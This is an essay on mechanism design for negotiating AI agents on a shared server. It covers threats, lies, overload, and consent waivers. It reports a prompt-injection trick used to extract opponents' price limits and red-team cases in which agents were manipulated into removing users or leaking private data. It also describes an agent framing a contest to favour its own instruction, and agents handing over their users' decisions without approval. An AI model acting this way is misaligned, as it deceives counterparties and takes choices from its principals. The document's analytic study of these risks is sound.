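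The recipient's preference is a poor guide in ordinary trade, though. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. If A used to restart B's crashed jobs for 0.5 and now asks for 1, B would prefer the old price as the baseline, although A never promised to keep it. An operator can handle both cases by setting the baseline at what each agent is entitled to.

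Blackmail passes even that test. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless the person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but the threat ties it to an unrelated demand. A could threaten to report a real violation by B unless B accepts 3. A monitor would have to notice the condition as well as the report. An operator could instead require agents to report every violation they find, so that A would not be free to offer silence in return for B's acceptance.

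The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that offers can coerce too. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article responds that the coercion seems to come from blocking the boats rather than from the offer. This distinction helps a designer, who can use a ban on interference to stop A from blocking B's access to another server without having to judge A's offers.

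If the operator has made lockouts impossible and both agents know it, the operator does not also need to ban threats of a lockout. But if B wrongly believed that only A could impose a lockout, A's bluff would move the split from (6, 4) to (6.5, 3.5).

### Arguments, omissions, lies and planted instructions

Agents can also change what the other side believes, or take over the instructions it follows.

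| Influence | Example on the server | Could a constraint forbid it? | What a monitor would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A will lock B out unless B accepts 3 | Yes, most simply by blocking the lockout | What A can do and what B is entitled to |
| Warning | The disk will fill up tonight | Only by suppressing useful information | Whether A is causing the problem, and why |
| Offer | A will do the joint work for 7 of the 10 | Not without ending the bargaining | Whether A is blocking B's alternatives |
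| Honest argument | Running B's job first saves both agents an hour | Not without making deals harder to find | Whether the claim is true |
| Selective disclosure | A mentions this week's good results but not last week's crashes | Only for facts that agents must always disclose | What A knew and did not tell B |
| Lie | B says it would earn 3 alone | Yes, if someone can check the fact | The truth, and whether B knew it |
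| Planted instruction | A's message poses as an order from B's company | Yes | Who wrote each instruction that B follows |

Under the Nash rule, an agent gains by exaggerating what it could earn alone. If B claims 3 instead of 2, the apparent surplus shrinks to 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 and the split becomes (5.5, 4.5). B gains 0.5, half of the exaggeration. A has the same incentive, but if both exaggerate by 2.5, their claims of 6.5 and 4.5 add up to 11. No division of the 10 then looks acceptable to both, and each agent loses the 2 it would have gained from an honest deal.

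The operator can detect this lie by measuring what each agent earns alone, but it may be unable to check B's claim that a company outside the server has offered B better terms.

Selective disclosure is harder to forbid because every statement may be true. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, one Mythos 5 agent was told to use the programming language Rust. It proposed settling the dispute with a performance contest, which it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and gave up their own instructions. They could have questioned the choice of contest, but only someone who read the Rust agent's reasoning would have known its motive.

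A planted instruction is closer to interference than to persuasion, because an agent that follows one serves someone else, whereas an agent that believes a lie still tries to serve its own company. If the operator's record gives only B's company the right to instruct B, a message disguised as an order from that company takes over something assigned to B's side, so the ban on interference can cover it.

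### What works in negotiations between AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which planting an instruction was among the most profitable tactics. In the competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The organisers measured how much value an agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other side was and how many messages the talks took.

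MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent, "Inject+Voss", that sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that it would not see their answers. It then used the answers to press for better terms. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction. On the server, an agent that learned B would accept anything above 2 could offer 2.1 and keep 7.9.

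Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 rate each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, although they earned less per deal in contract negotiations. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal but more often failed to reach one. Opponents frequently walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, did well. A monitor could hardly forbid that kind of friendliness without forbidding friendliness in general.

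Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its goals, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations had instructions to prepare similarly and to hide its analysis from the other side. This agent also ranked near the top for creating joint value and satisfying its opponents, so a ban on all concealment would remove a tactic that accompanied good results for both sides.

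The competition covered only one-off deals. Participants also chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped them.

Protecting the disagreement point could make tough bargaining more attractive. Suppose a friendly version of A fails to reach a deal 5% of the time, while a tough version gets 1 more from each deal but fails 25% of the time. If failure leads to lockouts, the friendly version earns 4.75 on average and the tough version earns 4.5. If the operator bars lockouts, the friendly version earns 5.9 and the tough version earns 6.25. A's company would then choose the tough version, even though this lowers the expected total from 9.8 to 9.

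### Whether agents notice a lie

Agents would need fewer rules against lying if they could detect lies themselves. Anthropic tested this ability with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. The listener relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

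In a negotiation, an agent may be the only source of information about its own alternatives, in which case no other report can expose a lie about them. The test is better evidence about claims that several agents can check, such as how busy the server is.

More suspicion would not always help. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact, so agents that distrusted a lone dissenter would miss facts they needed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

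### Agents talked into harmful actions

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and broad control of their own machines. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur.

One agent, Ash, had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server and turned away uninvolved users until its owner told it to stay. It refused to reveal its main memory file in full or to delete it. Other users lost access to Ash much as they would have in a lockout, although the complaint was justified and nobody had changed Ash's permissions.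 A monitor would have to judge whether the demands were proportionate to the harm to catch this.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but always gave in after the researcher reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. The document was harmless when Ash accepted it, so a monitor would have had to check every later edit.

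Cruder attempts failed. One agent refused instructions hidden in an image and ignored fake settings that supposedly turned off its safety rules. Two others rejected an email from someone who posed as their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, but they confirmed the owner's identity through one of those same accounts.

Whether an agent keeps a secret can also depend on how someone asks for it. An agent named Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email. An agent told to hide the lowest price it would accept could similarly reveal that price if a rival asked for its planning notes.

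### Overload without a single culprit

Suppose ten agents each send 30 requests a second to a queue that can handle 100. Any one of them would be harmless alone, but together they send 300, and the overload blocks everyone. If one agent stops, the other nine still send 270. Seven would have to stop before the queue could handle the rest, so no single agent is to blame.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach. If xᵢ is agent i's request, C the capacity and W the group's performance, it occurs when

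> x₁ + … + xₙ > C and W(x) < the minimum acceptable performance,

although some other division of the resource would satisfy both limits. The definition identifies a failure of the group without assigning a share of the blame to each agent.

In one run, Anthropic's job queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how similarly the agents act. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. When one agent decides to send requests faster, the others are likely to do so too.

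Better reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that more sophisticated agents can help or harm, depending on how much capacity there is per agent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested groups of three agents with room for only one. Groups of risk-averse agents caused an overload 25% of the time, and groups of optimists 89%. If each agent had tried to use the resource with probability ⅓, the rate would have been 25.9%. In the example with ten agents, the queue can serve three at full speed. If each agent sent requests with probability 0.3, the queue would still be overloaded about 35% of the time.

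Some resources also shrink when agents overuse them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake for twelve months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully. If they keep taking more, the stock shrinks until fishing ends.

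Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on this and two similar problems. Even the best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in only 53.3% of runs, and many models exhausted it in the first month. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. When a selfish newcomer joined, the share of GPT-4o runs in which the resource survived fell to 33.3%. Bargaining therefore helped protect the resource, but not reliably against an agent that cared only about its own profit.

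Newer models still have trouble managing shared resources. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four GPT, Gemini or Grok agents share an energy reserve. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running, and the agents could not communicate. They preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate, but overused it when demand was higher. At the highest level of scarcity, within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest. Calculations showed that even agents that cared only about their own supply could have sustained the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

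In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted the full year without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though this was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. During a lasting shortage, when the lake could not feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. It rose to 27.5% if the community started with a reserve of its own, mostly because agents shared the reserve instead of expelling anyone.

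### Remedies and what they cost

A designer can combine several remedies, since each deals with different problems:

| Remedy | Lies | Planted instructions | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | No effect | No effect | Prevent it if the total fits the capacity |
| Disclosure duties | Deter lies about facts that someone can check | No effect | Help if agents learn the capacity and one another's use |
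| Limits on messages and rounds | Leave short lies untouched | Stop long campaigns, but not short messages | Limit the load from the talks themselves |
| Leaving influence to bargaining | Depends on each agent's judgement | No protection | Works only if the agents reach and keep a deal |

A quota of 10 requests a second for each of ten agents keeps the total at or below 100, and an operator can enforce it without deciding who caused an overload. But if only three agents are busy, they can use only 30 of the 100, and the rest sits idle while their jobs wait. Letting agents lend unused quota reduces this waste and gives them something useful to bargain over.

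Quotas also need to cover total use. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, a researcher disabled a mail server with ten emails, each carrying an attachment of about 10 megabytes. In another, researchers asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted about an hour. One agent had also set up monitoring programs that would run indefinitely. An operator could limit total storage and give every background program an expiry time, although long jobs would then need renewing.

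Requiring agents to disclose information makes bluffing harder but can expose them to exploitation. If B must reveal that it would accept anything above 2 and A doesn't have to reveal anything, A can offer 2.1. If both must reveal what they can earn alone and apply the Nash rule, the result is (6, 4), but companies would still have to reveal business information they might prefer to keep private.

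Disclosure also does not ensure that agents give a fact its due weight. When Rehm showed voters a law that would expel a member, they passed it 8% of the time if a preview named the victim and 55% of the time if the expulsion would happen later. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion correctly.

Limits on messages and rounds would have cut short the hour-long exchange and the campaign against Ash, but the Inject+Voss trick needs only a few lines. Vaccaro and colleagues found that longer talks were more likely to fail, but this may be because difficult talks take longer. In that case, a cap could turn slow agreements into failures. On the server, if the failure rate rose from 5% to 15%, the agents would lose 0.4 on average. A cap can also leave agents too few messages to coordinate, as the limit of one round did in the dining philosophers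 test.

A stricter limit would allow only fixed fields, such as a price and a date, which leave little room for planted instructions. But agents could no longer ask which terms matter most to the other side. In the competition, asking questions was associated with more deals and more joint value. The format also affects which side gains more. In an example by Madmon and Tennenholtz, the two sides get payoffs of 5 and 3 if both use free-form language, and 3 and 5 if both use a structured format. Each loses 2 if they use different formats. Tossing a coin to choose one format for both gives each side 4 on average.

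The bargaining layer handles whatever these rules allow, including honest argument, private price limits and walking away. This keeps the talks useful, but it favours companies with better agents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than if both sides' agents had been equally capable. In one case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. A spending cap in the payment system would have stopped that purchase, however persuasive the seller was.

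## Who may waive the protection, and when consent counts

The ban on rewriting B's files costs the two companies 2 in total, even when B's company would gladly allow the rewriting. A waiver, meaning consent by the protected party, recovers that loss. To allow for waivers, a designer can redefine the amount of interference:

> N₁(π) = the expected number of A's actions under π that interfere with B and that no valid waiver covers.

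If B consents to the rewriting, the plan worth 12 satisfies N₁(π) = 0, and the split moves from (6, 4) to (7, 5).

The waiver should take effect only once the agents have agreed on the whole deal. Suppose rewriting the files would lower B's payoff by 1 and gain A nothing. If B gave the waiver before the talks, A could threaten to rewrite them, which would move the disagreement point from (4, 2) to (4, 1) and the split to (7.5, 4.5).

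### Rights that lapse and rights that people give up

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed waivable rights as a way around Sen's theorem, the result that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. Under his proposal, a right lapses when exercising it would leave its holder worse off after others respond. A response counts only if someone else has the right to make it or everyone prefers the result.

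In Sen's example, Prude wants to decline the book. But if Prude declines, Lewd will read it, and Prude would rather read it than let that happen, so Prude's right to decline lapses. Lewd keeps the right to read because the only response to using it is a change both want, in which Prude reads the book instead, and that is Lewd's favourite outcome. The ranking is then no longer circular, and Prude reads the book.

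On the server, B most wants to receive 5 and keep its files as they are. If B insists on this, A can withhold the extra money, which leaves B with 4. B's protection therefore lapses, and the agents reach (7, 5). A could not make the protection lapse by threatening to lock B out, because A has no right to do so.

However, a right that lapses automatically is risky on a real server. A would have to predict what B wants and how everyone would respond, and if A guessed wrong, it would rewrite B's files without anyone's agreement. An operator could more safely follow the principle in the title of Basu's *The right to give up rights* (1984), which deals with the same paradox, and keep B's protection in place until B chooses to give it up. *Notes on a utilitarian justification of rights* treats this power to release others from a duty as the special feature of a right, but notes that nobody can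 waive the right not to be murdered.

### Objections to trading rights

Prude and Lewd could also sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each would want to break it, since Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), from the blog Crooked Timber, objects that the state would have to enforce this contract. The law would then have to make the value judgements that free contracting was supposed to avoid.

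Enforcement is easier on the server. The operator can hold A's payment until A finishes, and a filter can stop A from touching any other files. B should also be able to change its mind, which is harder to arrange. Suppose A spends 0.8 preparing the rewriting, and B then threatens to withdraw consent unless it gets more. A has lost the 0.8 either way, so the two now bargain over a gain of 2.8 instead of 2. Each takes 1.4, and the final split is (6.6, 5.4) instead of (7, 5). If the preparation cost more than 2, A would expect to lose money and would never start. The operator could let B withdraw at any time but make it repay A's preparation costs.

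Harel and Nitzan (1987) proposed letting people trade rights directly. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, deny that this deserves to be called a libertarian solution to Sen's paradox. They focus on the earlier decision of who gets each right.

*On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) shows how much depends on that decision. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. Under the first rule, the smoker may smoke and the non-smoker may leave. Under the second, the smoker may smoke only with the non-smoker's permission. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, and the non-smoker most wants to stay in clean air. The first rule therefore ends with the smoker smoking and the non-smoker gone, and the second with nobody smoking. Giving permission is a strategic choice, and the non-smoker has no reason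 to give it without something in return. On the server, B's company gets its extra 1 only because the operator gave it the right to refuse.

### What makes consent valid

An agent can record consent that should not count. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent. The person must communicate their consent, act freely, have true and complete beliefs, and be mentally fit and paying attention. The consent must also comply with the rules of the system, and the other party must not mislead the person or hold them in subjection. For agents that act for companies, these criteria lead to five practical conditions.

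**Authority.** B's agent can waive only what B's company has allowed it to waive. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running, and from the delegator, who gives it a task. If A assigns B's agent part of the joint work, A becomes a delegator but gains no power to consent for B's company. A firm that hosts B's agent can shut it down but cannot consent for B's company either. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes ways to limit the authority an agent passes on, such as restricting it to some actions, capping how many times it can be passed on, or requiring several principals to approve. Requiring several approvals would suit a file that B shares with a third company.

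For its consent to count, B must know what it is allowing. Singh argues that people who click to accept a website's terms cannot foresee how companies will combine their data, and have to accept the terms as they stand. An agent can read long terms quickly but may not know which files its company cares about, so A should show B the exact changes it plans to make.

**Absence of threats.** A threat can reach B through someone else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, describes a landlord who makes a labourer an offer and tells a merchant not to trade with the labourer if the labourer refuses. The landlord may choose whom to trade with, yet the labourer ends up worse off than if the landlord had made no offer. On the server, A could tell agent C, whose business is worth 1 to B, to drop B unless B agrees to the rewriting. B would then get 3 instead of 4 by refusing,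 so B might accept 3.1. A monitor that read only A's messages to B would see an ordinary offer.

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) limits each consent to one receiver, one action and one goal, and any change requires new consent. In its main example, Facebook's early photo-tagging feature, a user who lets Facebook scan a photo to suggest a tag has not agreed to let it store facial data. Consent does not fade with time, so a parent who lends a child the car still consents after falling asleep. Agents that want a waiver to expire therefore have to write an expiry time into it.

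B's company must be able to withdraw consent, and the withdrawal must reach everyone who relies on that consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may keep acting on consent that no longer exists. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, in which an agent keeps its access after one authorisation ends if another independent one is still valid. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but A could keep editing B's files through a contractor's authorisation after B's company had withdrawn consent. When B's company withdraws a waiver of the ban on interference, all access should end, including access through other authorisations.

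If any of these conditions fails without A's knowledge, the rewriting still wrongs B's company, but A may not be to blame. Singh reports that the legal philosopher Larry Alexander draws a similar distinction between acting without real consent and acting without believing one has it. On the server, B's company could claim compensation in both cases, and the operator could impose sanctions only in the second.

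### A waiver record and the check on it

An operator can write most of these conditions into a record that a program can read. Apeiron and colleagues' model supplies the parties, the action and the goal. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns robots, adds a place, a time window, exclusions and a default rule that nobody may pass the consent on. With files in place of rooms, a waiver for the server could look like this:

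| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protected party | B's company |
| Signed by | Agent B, which may waive protection for up to 50 files at a time |
| Who may act | Agent A only |
| Permitted action | Edit the 40 files in B's reports folder after backing them up |
| Purpose | The joint job |
| Exclusions | Customer records, passwords and permissions |
| Payment | A deposits enough to bring B's total to 5 |
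| Valid | 9 p.m. to midnight, or until B's company withdraws it |

Before each edit, the filter would run this check:

1. Find out who controls the file. If A does, allow the edit.
2. Look for an active waiver from B's company that names A, this action and this file. If there is none, block the edit.
3. Confirm the time, the backup, the deposit and the exclusions.
4. Check the current register, not a stored copy, in case B's company has withdrawn the waiver or agent B's authority to sign it.
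5. Allow the edit and log it with the waiver's number.

A edits a report at ten o'clock, and the edit passes every step. If A gives the job to a helper agent, the helper fails step 2. If B's company withdraws the waiver at half past ten, A's next edit fails step 4, and B can restore the earlier versions from the backup.

The operator also has to track how each waiver ends. In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, consent becomes active if negotiation succeeds and is deferred if it fails. Active consent ends when the parties honour or violate its terms, one of them withdraws, or it expires unused. A would violate the waiver if it edited the files and then never did the joint job, even if every edit passed the filter. The researchers have not yet built the model into a working multi-agent system.

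Waivers that are valid individually may also be dangerous together. B might let A read its configuration one day and restart its jobs the next, without noticing that the two permissions together let A take over a job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session so it can reject forbidden combinations. The filter could do the same with waivers.

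No filter can determine from the record whether B understood the changes or felt threatened. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes this point about consent in general, noting that an institution can record a vote after manipulating the agenda or withholding important facts. Someone therefore has to check that B understood the changes and did not feel threatened before the waiver takes effect, and the operator must be able to cancel it if evidence of a threat appears later.

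### Agents that gave up their users' instructions

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, agents made concessions without such checks. The Mythos 5 agent assigned to Rust proposed a performance tournament, calling the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" in its reasoning. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed it the codebase, although their users had told them to use other languages.

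The losing agents needed no permission to stop sabotaging the others, since an order to rewrite a program does not authorise sabotage. They could also have stopped work and told their users about the conflict. But an order to use Go does not authorise an agent to accept Rust, so by handing over the codebase, they gave away a decision that belonged to their users.

Anthropic offers a partial defence when it notes that instructions have unstated limits. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes also cares about the size and the price. A user might rather lose a contest than have an agent spend hours fighting over a server. But the agents were only guessing at what their users wanted, and in many other truces they asked a human to step in. They could have held the tournament and treated the result as a recommendation until all three users confirmed it. This would have delayed the work, but a rewrite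 in the wrong language might have been worse.

The procedure also favoured the agent that proposed it. Speed is a reasonable test for this kind of program, but so are the time needed to finish the rewrite and the number of employees who can maintain the result. Rust might win on speed and TypeScript on maintenance, so the choice of test may decide the winner. Under Singh's criteria, the Rust agent's hidden motive matters most if it misled the others. Anthropic reports no false statement, and the other agents were copies of the same model, so they probably also knew that Rust programs run fast. Unlike the agents, the users had no opportunity to object. Given one, they could have chosen the tests before anyone ran them, or agreed to draw lots, which would have given each language a one in three chance.

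The tournament weakens the objection about enforcement. The losers kept the agreement although nobody forced them to, and they could have sabotaged the winner earlier. But copies of one model may keep promises to one another more readily than agents from rival companies would.

### Whether a waivable constraint becomes a price

A ban that B can waive differs from a fixed price on lockouts because B can refuse to sell. If the whole server is worth 50 to A, a fixed price of 10 would not protect B, since A could pay it and lock B out without B's consent. If A needed a waiver instead, B could keep its access or bargain with A from (6, 4) over a surplus of 40, in which case they would reach (26, 24).

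Repeated requests can weaken that power to refuse. Suppose B's agent wrongly agrees to a harmful request 1% of the time, independently of its other answers. If A asks 200 times, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 87%. If A must wait a week after each refusal, it can ask about 50 times in a year, and the chance falls to 39%. A cap on requests helps, but each request still needs to be checked. The actual risk may be higher than these figures, because A can learn from each refusal how to word the next request.

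Waivers can do harm even if every agent consents freely and makes no mistake. Until the 1930s, many American firms hired only workers who signed away their right to join a union. Congress made these "yellow-dog" contracts illegal in 1932. Basu explains how a government could justify such a ban even if each contract benefits both the worker and the firm. One more signature makes no noticeable difference to other workers, but thousands can leave everyone worse off, including those who signed.

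Suppose each of 100 agents on a server can earn 0.1 by waiving its protection against lockouts. Each waiver reduces every other agent's earnings by 0.002, because customers trust the server a little less. That is too little for any agent to notice, so all 100 sign waivers. Each gains 0.1 but loses 0.198 from the other 99 waivers, for a net loss of 0.098. A rule that nobody may waive this protection would make all of them better off. The operator could not decide case by case, because any single exception would seem harmless.

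Basu rejects a more common reason for banning such contracts, that one side is much more powerful. If courts cancelled agreements between rich and poor for that reason, the rich would stop dealing with the poor, who would find it harder to get loans. His objection also limits how far an operator should take Singh's criterion about power. If the operator cancelled every waiver that a small company gave a large one, large companies would take their joint work elsewhere.

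A narrower rule could cover emergencies. In a 1903 case that Basu cites, a tug's master demanded £1,000 to help a ship in danger, and the ship's master agreed. A court cancelled the agreement and set the payment at £200. An operator could similarly cancel a waiver that A demanded while B's jobs were crashing, and pay A a standard fee for its help.

### Unwaivable protections, waiting periods and human approval

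An operator can make a protection unwaivable, delay each waiver so that B has time to cancel it, or require a person at B's company to approve it. The best choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistaken waiver could do. Suppose A makes 100 requests, of which 95 would each bring the companies a joint gain of 2 and the other 5 would only cause harm. B's agent approves all the good requests and one of the 5 harmful ones.

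Suppose a one-day wait lowers each gain to 1.9 but halves the mistakes, because threats and false urgency lose some of their force. Human review costs 0.3 per request and lets through only one harmful request in 50. The table shows the expected total over all 100 requests:

| Harm from each bad waiver | Agent decides alone | One-day wait | Human approval | No waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **187** | 179 | 159.7 | 0 |
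| 30 | 160 | **165.5** | 157 | 0 |
| 300 | −110 | 30.5 | **130** | 0 |
| 3,000 | −2,810 | −1,319.5 | −140 | **0** |

The exact figures depend on these assumptions, but their order does not change easily. An agent could decide alone to waive the protection for files that B can restore in a minute. A waiting period suits larger, non-urgent changes, though it does little against a threat that A can sustain for longer than the wait. A person should decide about changes that could stop B's business for days. Nobody should be able to waive the protection against permanent lockouts.

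Human approval works only if people read the requests. Someone who receives hundreds a day may start approving them unread, and would then catch no more mistakes than the agent does. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* discusses designs that ask people for consent less often. B's company could approve a general rule in advance, such as one that lets A edit up to ten files if there is a backup. But *The Axiom of Consent* cautions that consent in one area does not carry over to another, so this rule would not let A edit B's permissions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends separate confirmation for some actions and a log that the user can read, which would help B's company notice if its agent started agreeing too easily.

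An agent should not be able to waive its power to withdraw consent. Otherwise A could buy a permanent waiver from B. Basu recalls that John Stuart Mill opposed voluntary slavery partly because people cannot judge their own interests over very long periods. Basu finds Mill's line against very long contracts rather arbitrary, but an operator can avoid the problem by making every waiver expire and letting B renew it.

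B also cannot waive protections that belong to others. If B's files contain its customers' records, B's consent covers B's own loss but not the customers'. A would need their consent too, or the operator would have to exclude those records from every waiver.

Sepe, a professor of law and finance, argues against restricting contracts to protect less sophisticated parties. They learn to make better agreements through experience, and restrictions limit their learning and their autonomy. This is a good reason to let B's agent make small mistakes with files it can restore. It is a weaker reason to let B's company permanently sell its access, because the company would then have no further deals on the server to learn from.
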